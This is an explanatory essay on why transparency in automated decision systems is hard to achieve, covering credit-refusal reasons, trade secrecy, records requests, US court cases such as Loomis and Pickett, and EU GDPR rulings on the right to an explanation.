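# Why transparency is hard to achieve in automated decision-making

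## What transparency in automated decisions means and what it is meant to achieve

An automated decision system is software that makes, or strongly influences, a decision about a person. Lenders use such systems to score applicants, employers use them to sift CVs, public agencies use them to check benefit claims, and judges in many US states see software estimates of whether a prisoner will reoffend. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. Usually one organisation, the vendor, builds the system and another, the deployer, uses it to make decisions. A bank that writes its own scoring software is both vendor and deployer.

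Almost everyone who writes principles for automated decision systems asks for transparency, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) reviewed 41 studies and reports in *State of the Evidence* and found no uniform vocabulary. Some writers mean only the release of information, while others include testing by outsiders. Under one definition in the review, from the journalism scholars Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska, the purpose of disclosure is to let interested parties monitor, check, criticise or intervene. Stating this purpose is useful because it gives a way to tell whether a particular disclosure has worked.

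Lawmakers also disagree about how much software must contribute to a decision before disclosure is required. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments, showing an official a score is enough, even if the official makes the final decision. The technology can be anything from fixed rules to generative AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency chose a narrower test, covering technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The law firm summary *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, from Faegre Drinker, explains that "substantially replaces" means deciding without human involvement. A California business therefore falls outside these rules if a human reviewer is sufficiently involved, even if the score heavily influences that reviewer. Colorado's new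 statute, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, falls between the two. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The broad reading fits current practice better. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. A banker who bases a decision on such a memo is involved, but the software has already selected what the banker reads.

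### One credit application, step by step

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan. The bank could first tell her that an automated system will assess her application. This is the easiest disclosure to make, and the others depend on it, since she can't ask about software she doesn't know exists. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to give notice before decisions and to publish an impact assessment of each system. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks in Colorado will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers.

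The system then gathers her answers on the form, her credit file and perhaps records of her rent and employment. Here the bank could disclose which records it used, where they came from and what they contain. The contents matter because files contain mistakes. The choice of records matters too, because a record that looks innocent can be a proxy, or stand-in, for a characteristic such as race that a lender is not allowed to consider. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can be proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Colorado's law goes further than most on this step by requiring a bank that refuses a loan to show the customer all the data the AI used and offer a way to correct it.

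Next, a model turns the data into a score. The bank could disclose the model's rules or weights, but how much people would learn from them depends on the kind of model. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to trace and recompute its result. The usual example is a table that awards points for each factor. With a black-box model, people cannot follow the path from input to output, even if they have full access to the model. In either case, people may learn little from the source code alone. Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, points out that a machine-learning system consists of both algorithms and data, and that access to only one of them may not be very informative.

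The bank compares the score with a pass mark, and some of the resulting decisions will be wrong. It could publish how often this happens, but it would be more informative to publish the error profile, which is how the mistakes divide between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, and between groups of people. For example, two systems might each decide 1,000 applications and get 100 wrong. One refuses 80 people who would have repaid and approves 20 who default, and the other does the reverse. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but the first wrongly refuses four times as many people. Banks can see when a borrower defaults, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so any published rate of wrongful refusals is partly an estimate.

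The bank turns our applicant down and writes to her with its reasons. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sets out the standard for such letters in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the federal rule about credit refusals. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The agency considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

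The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of picking the reasons from a points score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The choice can change which reasons the letter gives. In the invented figures below, the pass mark is 70.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
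|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 31 | 1 | 42 | 12 |
| Debt relative to income | 15 | 20 | 5 | 17 | 2 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Age of automobile | 10 | 8 | none | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 71 | | 81 | |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method yields length of residence and debt, and the second yields payment history and length of residence. Neither letter is false, but a reader of the first would try to pay down debt, and a reader of the second would worry about late payments. The bank has this much choice over which reasons to give even with four factors and a points table. It has more when it must work out the reasons for a black-box model's score with a separate post-hoc method, meaning one applied after the model has produced its output.

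### What disclosure is for

Advocates of disclosure expect it to let people contest errors, expose bias, let the public oversee powerful institutions, improve systems, and lead people to trust the systems that deserve it. For each benefit, someone must release the information, it must be true, and someone who receives it must be able to understand it and act on it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the benefit is lost, although the condition most likely to fail varies from one benefit to the next.

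One purpose of transparency is to let people contest errors. Suppose the applicant has lived at her address for nine years, but her file says nine months. A letter that cites "length of residence" is accurate and she understands it, but she may conclude that the bank considers nine years too short. To find the error, she needs to see the entry in her file as well as the reason. Even then, a correction helps only if the bank must reconsider, or if she can take the corrected file to another lender.

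Bias is harder for an individual to detect, because no single letter can reveal it. Finding out whether a system wrongly refuses one group more often than another requires comparing errors across thousands of decisions. Whoever does this needs statistical skill, access to the records, and the authority to act on the result. The duty to give reasons might still prevent discrimination, even if hardly anyone reads the letters. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on lenders that use complex algorithms, repeats an argument from earlier court rulings that creditors who know they must explain themselves will hesitate to discriminate. This is plausible, but the circular supports it only with reasoning about incentives, drawn from court opinions and a Senate report, and gives no measurements. The agency withdrew the circular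 in May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list records, but this did not repeal the statutory duty to give reasons.

Public oversight often fails at the first step, which is getting information from the government. Valderrama and colleagues describe a case in which researchers sent 30 Brazilian municipalities a questionnaire about facial recognition on public transport, where cities use it to catch people who misuse discounted fares. Twenty replied at least in part. Fourteen of those said they used the technology, and only six of the fourteen answered every question. The researchers thought a lack of resources explained some of the gaps, but well-funded cities were also reluctant to answer.

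Transparency works most directly when the aim is to improve the system, because the people who learn of a fault can also fix it. Weller cites an image classifier that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in tests. An explanation method showed that it might be relying on snow in the background. A developer who learns this can retrain the model before anyone depends on it.

Trust differs from the other benefits because a deployer can obtain it without any of the links holding. Weller recalls an experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library copying machine. With no explanation, 60 per cent of their requests succeeded. When they added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent succeeded, and with a real reason (being in a rush), 94 per cent did. Letting someone go first at a photocopier is a small favour, and people may well examine the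 reasons for a refused loan more closely. Still, the result is a reason not to treat readers' satisfaction as evidence that an explanation is good. An explanation needs to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output and does not merely sound plausible.

### Who receives the information

Transparency requires that someone can understand the decision, but different people need different information. Decision subjects want to know what data the deployer held about them, what counted against them, and what they could change. They rarely need the model's weights. The public and the press want to know whether a system exists, what it is for, and how well it works overall. Courts and regulators may need everything, including the model and the records of individual decisions, and they can compel disclosure and keep the material confidential.

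Published information about an automated system also reaches the vendor's competitors. This is why vendors invoke trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publication also reaches people who might game the system by changing what it measures about them to get a result they do not merit. One response is differentiated disclosure, which gives different information to the public, decision subjects, courts, regulators and auditors. A definition of transparency by the public-administration scholar Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, which Valderrama and colleagues discuss, partly reflects this approach, since it requires that independent experts be able to inspect the data and code but does not require publication to everyone.

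A policy that relies on educating the public to close the remaining gap may shift the work of scrutiny to individual users, as Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) warn in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*. They accept that knowledge of AI can empower people, but under such a policy users may have to educate themselves and act on their own, which is a lot to ask of a refused borrower.

Weller also distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. An explanation that helps a borrower challenge a refusal benefits the borrower who reads it. One designed to keep a customer using a product, or to prompt a purchase, is addressed to the customer but benefits the deployer. Such an explanation may still be faithful, but the deployer may have chosen it from many faithful explanations because it suits the deployer's goals.

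### When more disclosure does not help

Transparency does not make a decision fair. A bank could publish a scoring table that deducts points for living in a poor neighbourhood, apply it without error and give every refused applicant an accurate reason. Everyone would know about the unfairness, but it would continue until someone with the power to change the table did so. Valderrama and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability, but not as a substitute for it or a guarantee of it.

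Disclosure sometimes does harm. Releasing the data behind a system can expose the people it describes, and Weller also notes that full openness makes a system easier to game and weakens the incentive to develop new ones. In an example from traffic theory, six drivers cross a road network, each choosing the quickest route. When they learn of an extra link road, each again picks the quickest route, but all six journeys take longer because the new choices crowd the same stretches of road. The example depends on congestion, so it does not apply directly to a loan refusal, but it disproves the general claim that more true information always leaves people better off.

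Weller also cautions that if a self-driving car passes demanding safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, it may make sense to proceed without fully understanding how it works. Engineers might save more lives by working directly on safety than by trying to understand the system. This argument is weaker for credit or bail decisions, where errors are harder to observe than a crash and a person may be owed a reason whatever the error rate.

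### Where the chain breaks

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms, and both Valderrama and colleagues and Larsson and colleagues build on the distinction. The first is deliberate secrecy, intended to protect intellectual property, state secrets or privacy, or to prevent gaming. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and what Burrell calls "human styles of semantic interpretation". A model may combine thousands of inputs in ways that correspond to no reason a person would give. Training or expert help can remedy the lack of knowledge, but the mismatch remains even for a skilled programmer who can see all of the model's weights.

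Organisations sometimes deliberately withhold information about their automated decisions. They may claim trade secrecy, even where the law gives decision subjects a right to an explanation, or fear that people will game the system. A less familiar reason is the worry that they will lose control over how outsiders interpret what they disclose. Even when a deployer discloses a black-box model in full, it is of little use to a reader who cannot understand it. Post-hoc explanations are meant to solve this problem by giving the reader something understandable, but the reader cannot easily tell whether they are faithful to the model. The same is true of a language model's account of its own decision.

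The fourth link can fail because people have no right of appeal, or because of how they respond to explanations. A reader who has received a clear explanation may show over-reliance, accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and never lodge the challenge that the explanation was supposed to make possible. Burrell's scheme does not cover this failure, because nothing is hidden from the reader. One break can also lead to another. When a vendor keeps its model secret, for example, outsiders cannot check whether the explanations it does release are true.

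## How trade secrecy keeps decision systems closed

A vendor does not need anyone's permission to treat its software as a trade secret. Under the test most American states use, the information must be valuable because it is secret, the company must take reasonable precautions to protect it, and competitors must not be able to discover it easily by legitimate means. Moore (2017) notes in *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* that companies file no formal application and that protection lasts as long as the precautions do. No official checks the claim when a company makes it, so a company can call something a trade secret for years before a judge considers whether it is one.

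### Which parts of a system qualify

The test for a trade secret applies to particular pieces of information, so a company that calls its whole system a trade secret is making several claims at once, some stronger than others.

Source code usually qualifies as a trade secret because a rival who obtained it could skip much of the work of writing a competing product. The case is also strong for a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, because the developer spent money on data and computing to produce them, and anyone with both the weights and the code can run the model. A simple points table doesn't qualify if the deployer prints it in a manual that anyone can read, because it is no longer secret.

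Whether a company can claim data as a trade secret depends on where the data came from. *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency* (Rowe and Prior, 2022) reports that when the economist Jennifer Doleac asked for data from ShotSpotter, whose microphones listen for gunfire in more than 100 American cities, its chief executive told her the data would cost $50,000 per city. That price suggests the data have commercial value. A single public court record does not have this kind of value, because a rival can copy it too, but a carefully assembled collection of such records might.

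Validation results, which show how well a system performed in tests, are harder to defend as secrets. A test report may describe the variables and settings that the developer tried, which could help a rival, but the error rates themselves reveal much less. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a deployer can publish error rates, and how they differ between groups, without endangering trade secrets. A competitor who learns that a model wrongly refuses 8 per cent of good borrowers still doesn't know how to build the model. The vendor might lose customers, but only because they learned how well the system performs. American courts sometimes protect records of failed experiments, since these save a rival from repeating them. A vendor might claim the same protection for bad test results, but the claim would be weak for an overall error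 rate, which doesn't show a rival which approach to avoid.

Patents and copyright protect most of these parts less well. To get a patent, an inventor must publish enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce the invention, and the patent eventually expires. Nobody can patent an abstract idea, such as a mathematical formula, but a patent can cover a process that uses one. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a method of curing rubber that relied on a formula, because the inventors claimed the whole industrial process. Moore cites this case but slightly overstates the limits of patents when he concludes that only trade secrecy gives algorithms meaningful protection. A credit score, though, is much closer to a bare formula than the rubber process was. Copyright covers the code as a programmer wrote it, but a rival may write different code that performs the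 same calculation. Copyright does not cover individual facts in a dataset, and it may not cover weights either, since no person wrote them.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that it helps companies recover what they spend on development. Suppose a small company spends three years and several million dollars collecting loan records, training a credit model and testing it. If the law made the company publish the weights, a rival could sell the same model the next day at a lower price, because it would have no development costs to recover. Other companies might then decide not to invest in better models.

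Cofone and Strandburg accept that this kind of free riding can be a problem, but they think it affects far fewer systems than vendors claim. When a public agency writes its own software, taxpayers have already paid for it. When an agency commissions a system to its own specification, the vendor can include the development costs in the price. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a product that a vendor sells off the shelf to many customers, because each sale recovers only part of the cost. Even then, being first to market may give the vendor enough of an advantage without secrecy.

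The law normally limits trade secrecy by allowing rivals to take a product apart to see how it works, or to invent the same thing independently, but this limit works poorly for decision systems. A manufacturer can buy a competitor's engine and dismantle it. A bank's credit model is much harder to reconstruct, because its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants and only the bank has the repayment records used to tune it. Rivals can sometimes copy a model by sending it large numbers of queries, but few lenders give outsiders that kind of access. The secret may therefore last much longer than its owner needs to recover the investment.

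Secrecy also makes it harder for the market to reward good systems. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision systems are often "credence goods", the economists' term for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. A court that detains people with high risk scores never learns how many of them would have stayed out of trouble. If it can't see proper test results either, it may keep paying for a bad product.

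There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure would reduce investment. Cofone and Strandburg cite research which found that fuller patent disclosure led to more follow-on innovation. This research doesn't settle the question, because a patent holder keeps exclusive rights after publication and the owner of a trade secret does not.

### Requests for public records

The federal Freedom of Information Act and similar laws in all 50 states let people request government records. Bloch-Wehba (2020) argues in *Access to Algorithms* that these requests have an advantage over lawsuits by people harmed by a decision, who are often poor. A newspaper or campaign group can request the records instead, even if the decision did not affect it.

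Vendors have a reason to resist disclosure, because they can reasonably expect that anything an agency releases to a journalist will also reach their competitors. *Transparency's AI Problem*, a Knight Institute essay on AI and open government, reports that businesses make the overwhelming majority of federal records requests.

Exemption 4 of the federal Act allows agencies to withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". For information to count as confidential, lower courts had generally required that its release be likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.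 An error rate that failed the trade secret test might therefore still qualify as confidential. In 2016, however, Congress had barred agencies from withholding records under most exemptions unless they could foresee harm from release. The Knight Institute essay describes the combined effect of the two changes as uncertain.

An agency also does not have to release records it does not control. If a vendor licenses its software to an agency and keeps control of the code, courts may find that the agency has nothing to disclose. The Knight Institute essay cites the dozens of requests NASA received in 2003 about the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Requesters could not get records held by the main contractor, United Space Alliance. The same gap matters for AI because nearly half of the 157 federal uses in one survey came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them.

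For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 open records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs used by state and local governments. They wanted to learn what policy choices the software contained and to judge how useful and fair it was. In almost every case, they did not receive enough information to do this. They found some trade secrecy claims too broad, but concluded that poor documentation was a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Governments often had no adequate records of what they wanted an algorithm to achieve, how the vendor had developed it, or how well it worked.

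Later research supports part of this conclusion. Selin and Butcher (2024) studied how 248 state agencies handled an identical records request and found that the strictness of state law only partly explained how much they disclosed. An agency's function, policy mission and leadership also made a difference. This fits the view that administrative habits matter as much as legal rules, but the study was about openness in general and doesn't show how often a vendor's objection decides the outcome. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), a study of public records law and city technology such as licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors, found that officials regularly relied on exemptions, often citing law enforcement, even in states that define public records broadly. In such cases an official may be withholding a record that exists, for reasons unrelated to trade secrets.

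Trade secrecy can also cause records to be missing, so the two obstacles are hard to separate. If a vendor refuses to give its test results to an agency, the agency can truthfully tell a requester that it has no such records. Brauneis and Goodman recognised this connection, since they recommended that contractors tell agencies more about how they develop their algorithms. Their study came before the 2019 ruling, which may encourage more confidentiality claims where state courts follow federal law. Their evidence is good reason to think that narrowing the trade secrecy exemption alone would not produce much disclosure. It is weaker evidence that trade secrecy matters less than poor record-keeping, because 42 requests about six programs are too few to rank the obstacles across government.

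### When the agency cannot see inside either

The Houston school district used software from the company SAS to estimate from test results how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. The district relied on these scores when deciding which teachers to dismiss. SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets and did not share them with the district, so neither the district nor a teacher could check a score by recomputing it.

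The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal court let its main claim proceed. The court reasoned that teachers could lose their jobs over a mistaken score they had no meaningful way to check, which might violate their constitutional right to due process, or fair procedures. It rejected the union's other constitutional claims and did not order SAS to reveal anything. If a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the court said, the proper remedy was to end the policy and leave the secret intact. The parties settled before trial later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

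Under the ruling, a vendor may be entitled to keep its method secret, but that does not entitle a government to use the method to take away someone's job. Vendors and agencies often treat these two questions as one. Bloch-Wehba finds similar reasoning in cases about health care, welfare and criminal justice, where courts have repeatedly required standards that people can find out and challenge. Litigants in many of these cases also obtained important information about the systems. They had more success than Brauneis and Goodman, probably in part because a judge can order a reluctant party to answer. People also tend to sue when they have a strong case and a lawyer, so their success may not be typical.

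Other contracts prevent an agency from releasing information it does have. Rowe and Prior cite a 2015 agreement that barred the city of Fresno, California, from disclosing ShotSpotter's data, on the ground that the data were trade secrets. An official who receives a records request then faces a conflict between the contract and the public records law, and refusing may seem safer than risking a dispute with the vendor.

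### Secrecy claims in criminal courts

The best-known court case is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. It rated Loomis high on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The judge still mentioned them among the reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

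Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because Northpointe's secrecy made it impossible to test the scores' accuracy. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not know which population the tool had compared him with, and that it might have been people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The state's highest court ruled unanimously against Loomis, but said judges may not use a COMPAS score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. The trial judge had relied on other factors too, and said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. According to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016), the court also required future reports to warn judges that nobody had yet studied the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin, and that some research had raised questions about whether it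 disproportionately rated minorities as high risk.

The court responded to the secrecy objection by pointing out that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records used in the assessment and dispute the resulting scores. This is only a partial answer, because a loan applicant who can correct her address and income in the bank's file still can't tell whether the bank gives them sensible weight. Similarly, a judge who reads the warning that a score may be unreliable has no way of knowing how far to discount it.

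A New Jersey defendant had more success. According to Gintis's summary of the facts in *State v. Pickett*, the state charged Corey Pickett with murder in 2017 and wanted to show that his DNA matched traces on two revolvers and a ski mask found near the scene. The evidence came from TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA samples that are very small or contain material from several people. It uses probabilistic genotyping, which calculates how much better the evidence fits if the suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so that an expert could look for errors. The program's maker, Cybergenetics, objected that the code was a trade secret, and the trial court refused the request.

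In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the Superior Court of NewJersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision. Without the code, they wrote in a passage quoted by LexBlog, "a defendant’s right to present a complete defense may be substantially compromised". Courts in other states had refused similar requests, but according to Criminal Legal News, the judges called those rulings a "house of cards" because later courts had repeated an observation from one early case without examining it. New Jersey also had its own precedent. MDMC's *New Jersey Appellate Division Compels Discovery of Source Code of Software* reports that in 2008 the state's supreme court required a breathalyser maker to disclose its code to the defence in a drink-driving case.

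The ruling let an independent expert examine TrueAllele's code but did not make it public. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief supporting disclosure, explains in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) that the examination would come before a hearing on whether the jury should see the DNA evidence. The expert would work under a protective order, a court order that restricts who may see confidential material and how they may use it. The appeal judges wanted the order to have "teeth", and listed penalties including professional discipline and prosecution for criminal contempt. They did not decide whether the software was reliable.

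The trade secret privilege is a rule of evidence that can allow a company to withhold relevant information from a court case. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts do not need this privilege because the ordinary rules already protect vendors. A defendant must show that the information is relevant, and the judge can then issue a protective order. The privilege mainly adds a way to keep the evidence from the defence altogether.

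A vendor might reply that no penalty can make leaked code secret again, and that a defence expert may also work for the vendor's competitors. Judges face these reasonable concerns in commercial lawsuits too, where the person asking for the secret may be a direct rival. A murder defendant has much less commercial use for the code of DNA software. Wexler's argument is therefore persuasive about access for the defence. Access under a protective order does less for the public, because an expert who finds a fault may not be free to tell anyone outside the case.

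Prosecutors sometimes avoid a ruling on disclosure by withdrawing the evidence. Rowe and Prior describe the case of Michael Williams, whom Chicago police accused of shooting a passenger in his car in 2020. There was no eyewitness, gun or motive, and the case depended on ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system. Its algorithm first classified the sound as a firecracker, with 98 per cent confidence, and placed it about a mile from the alleged scene. One employee changed the label to a gunshot, and months later another moved the location to where a camera had recorded Williams's car. When defence lawyers asked for the company's operating procedures and challenged these changes, prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence and later dropped the case. Williams had spent eleven months in jail, and the court never ruled on whether the company had to disclose its procedures.

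### Secrets that are merely embarrassing

ShotSpotter refused to name the employees who changed its results. The names would have been of little use to a rival, but they might have helped the defence show how much of the evidence came from human judgement. *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) describes how companies more widely have learned to delay or prevent disclosure by calling sensitive or embarrassing information a trade secret, even when it is unlike the formulas and designs that the law traditionally protects. *Confidentiality Creep and Opportunistic Privacy* (Levine, 2017) calls the gradual spread of such claims to new kinds of information "confidentiality creep".

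These legal scholars work from cases and examples, so their work does not show how common the practice is. But the incentives make it likely, because a company loses little by claiming too much when nobody examines the claim unless an opponent has the time and money to fight it. Public bodies do it too. Cofone and Strandburg report that New York City officials have cited trade secrecy, along with the fear that parents would game the system, as reasons for not explaining the lottery that assigns children to schools. Such a claim can be tested by asking what a competitor could do with the information. If the only likely effect of disclosure is criticism, the argument about protecting investment does not apply.

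### Using the contract to require disclosure

Rowe and Prior want governments to settle access to a vendor's trade secrets before they buy a system, because a vendor that still wants the sale has a reason to compromise. By the time a case reaches trial, the agency has already paid and may depend on the software. The contract can specify who may see the information, what they may see, and when and how. A city could demand extensive access to a tool that produces evidence for criminal trials and accept less for one that schedules routine administrative work.

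Trade secret law has never required total secrecy. An owner keeps legal protection after showing an idea to someone who has promised confidentiality. This helps to solve what economists call Arrow's information paradox, in which a buyer cannot tell what an idea is worth without seeing it but may no longer need to pay once they have. An agency can use the same mechanism to let an auditor or a defence expert examine a model.

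The Knight Institute essay suggests that agencies consider a bidder's openness as well as its price, and make contracts conditional on sharing data. Brauneis and Goodman's results suggest that contracts should also require the vendor to write down its main policy choices and test results and deliver them to the agency, because permission to disclose records is of little use if the records don't exist.

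Rowe and Prior expect police departments to cooperate because courts may exclude evidence from secret, untested software. This incentive is weaker than it looks. In Chicago, prosecutors could drop the ShotSpotter evidence against Williams while police kept responding to the system's alerts. According to an analysis that Rowe and Prior cite, 89 per cent of those alerts over about two years were unrelated to guns, and most of the resulting police visits would never have come before a judge. A small town may also have little bargaining power against a large vendor, and some agencies may prefer not to know about faults in a system they have publicly defended.

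Legislation avoids the need to bargain over each purchase. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to remove trade secret protection from the tools courts use to assess defendants before trial, and to require public access to those tools. Rowe and Prior consider this a bold step, but they think cities can change their purchasing policies more easily than legislatures can change trade secret law. Neither Idaho's statute nor better public contracts would help someone refused a loan by a private bank. The applicant is not a party to the contract between the bank and its vendor, and neither company has much reason to negotiate for disclosure on the applicant's behalf.

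## How European courts weigh trade secrets against the right to an explanation

In the European Union, a refused applicant has her own legal claim to information, regardless of the contract between her bank and its vendor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her demand it from any controller, meaning any organisation that decides why and how to process her personal data, whether a private credit bureau or a public agency. Trade secrets can limit what she receives, and courts have spent the past few years working out by how much.

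### Two linked articles

Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Paragraph 1(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. This right applies "at least" to the kind of decisions that Article 22 regulates.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision.

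The GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing seemed not to cover credit bureaus. SCHUFA, a German bureau, calculates a score and sends it to a bank, which then accepts or refuses the applicant. If the applicant complained, SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, and the bank could refer the applicant back to SCHUFA. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, describes applicants being sent back and forth in this way for decades.

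In December 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else, such as a bank, relies heavily on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. The bureau, which knows how the score was calculated, then has to answer for the decision. According to PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023), the ruling makes scoring lawful only under certain conditions. California's rules exempt systems with enough human involvement, but in Europe a score can count as an automated decision even when a bank clerk makes the final decision, provided the clerk relies heavily on the score.

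The ruling left open how much a bureau must explain, and how an applicant can show that the bank relied on the score.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case referred to the Court of Justice of the European Union from Vienna, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that a trade secret protected the rest. Yet the information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

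Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm challenged the order, and in October 2019 a federal court found that the firm had broken the GDPR. That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declined. The city thought the firm had already provided enough information, although the firm had sent CK nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court again, and Vienna's administrative court had to determine exactly what information the firm had to give her.

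The court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK should receive the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex, together with the mathematical formula and the value the firm had assigned her for each factor. She should also be told the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the firm should give her a list of scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

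With this material, CK or someone helping her could have recomputed the score and used the list of other scores to check whether the firm had applied the rule it described. The Viennese judges thought that anything less would make the right to an explanation useless, since a firm could send false information without being caught. They asked the EU Court whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

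### What counts as an explanation

On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and of the result it produced for them. This had been open to doubt because the word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, but not in Article 15 or Article 22. The court relied on the purpose of the law, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. A controller cannot refuse to give an explanation because its system is complicated.

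The firm must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because few people could follow either. The Court also relied on official guidelines under which the firm need not disclose its full algorithm, so an applicant generally cannot insist on receiving it as her explanation.

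The word "actually" in CK's case means that an explanation has to be faithful as well as easy to read. If the profile the phone operator received differed from the one the firm showed CK, she was entitled to see the operator's version and have the difference explained.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The car loan applicant, for example, had lived at her address for nine years, but her file said nine months. She got only 5 points for length of residence and fell 10 points short of the pass mark. If the table awards 15 points for more than five years at an address, telling her this in a letter would show her that correcting that one entry would have got her the loan.

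This form of explanation is useful, but it falls short of what the Viennese court wanted. CK can check whether her address is correct, because the general right of access covers her data, but she cannot check whether the firm treated the address as it claims. The EU Court did not require an explanation detailed enough for its reader to test. It rejected the formula as an explanation partly because the formula would be hard to read, but an applicant's expert may need it even if most applicants could not use it.

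### Showing the secret to a judge

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business or trade secret. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the outcome has to depend on the circumstances of each case. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see.

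The procedure lets the authority or court, rather than the firm, decide what stays secret. It can first check whether the material is a trade secret under the EU definition, which resembles the American one. If it is, the court can still order full or partial disclosure, as long as this goes no further than the applicant's rights require. The preamble to the GDPR says that protecting secrets should not be a reason to withhold all information. Data protection authorities are well placed to do this work because they can demand all the information they need from a controller, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

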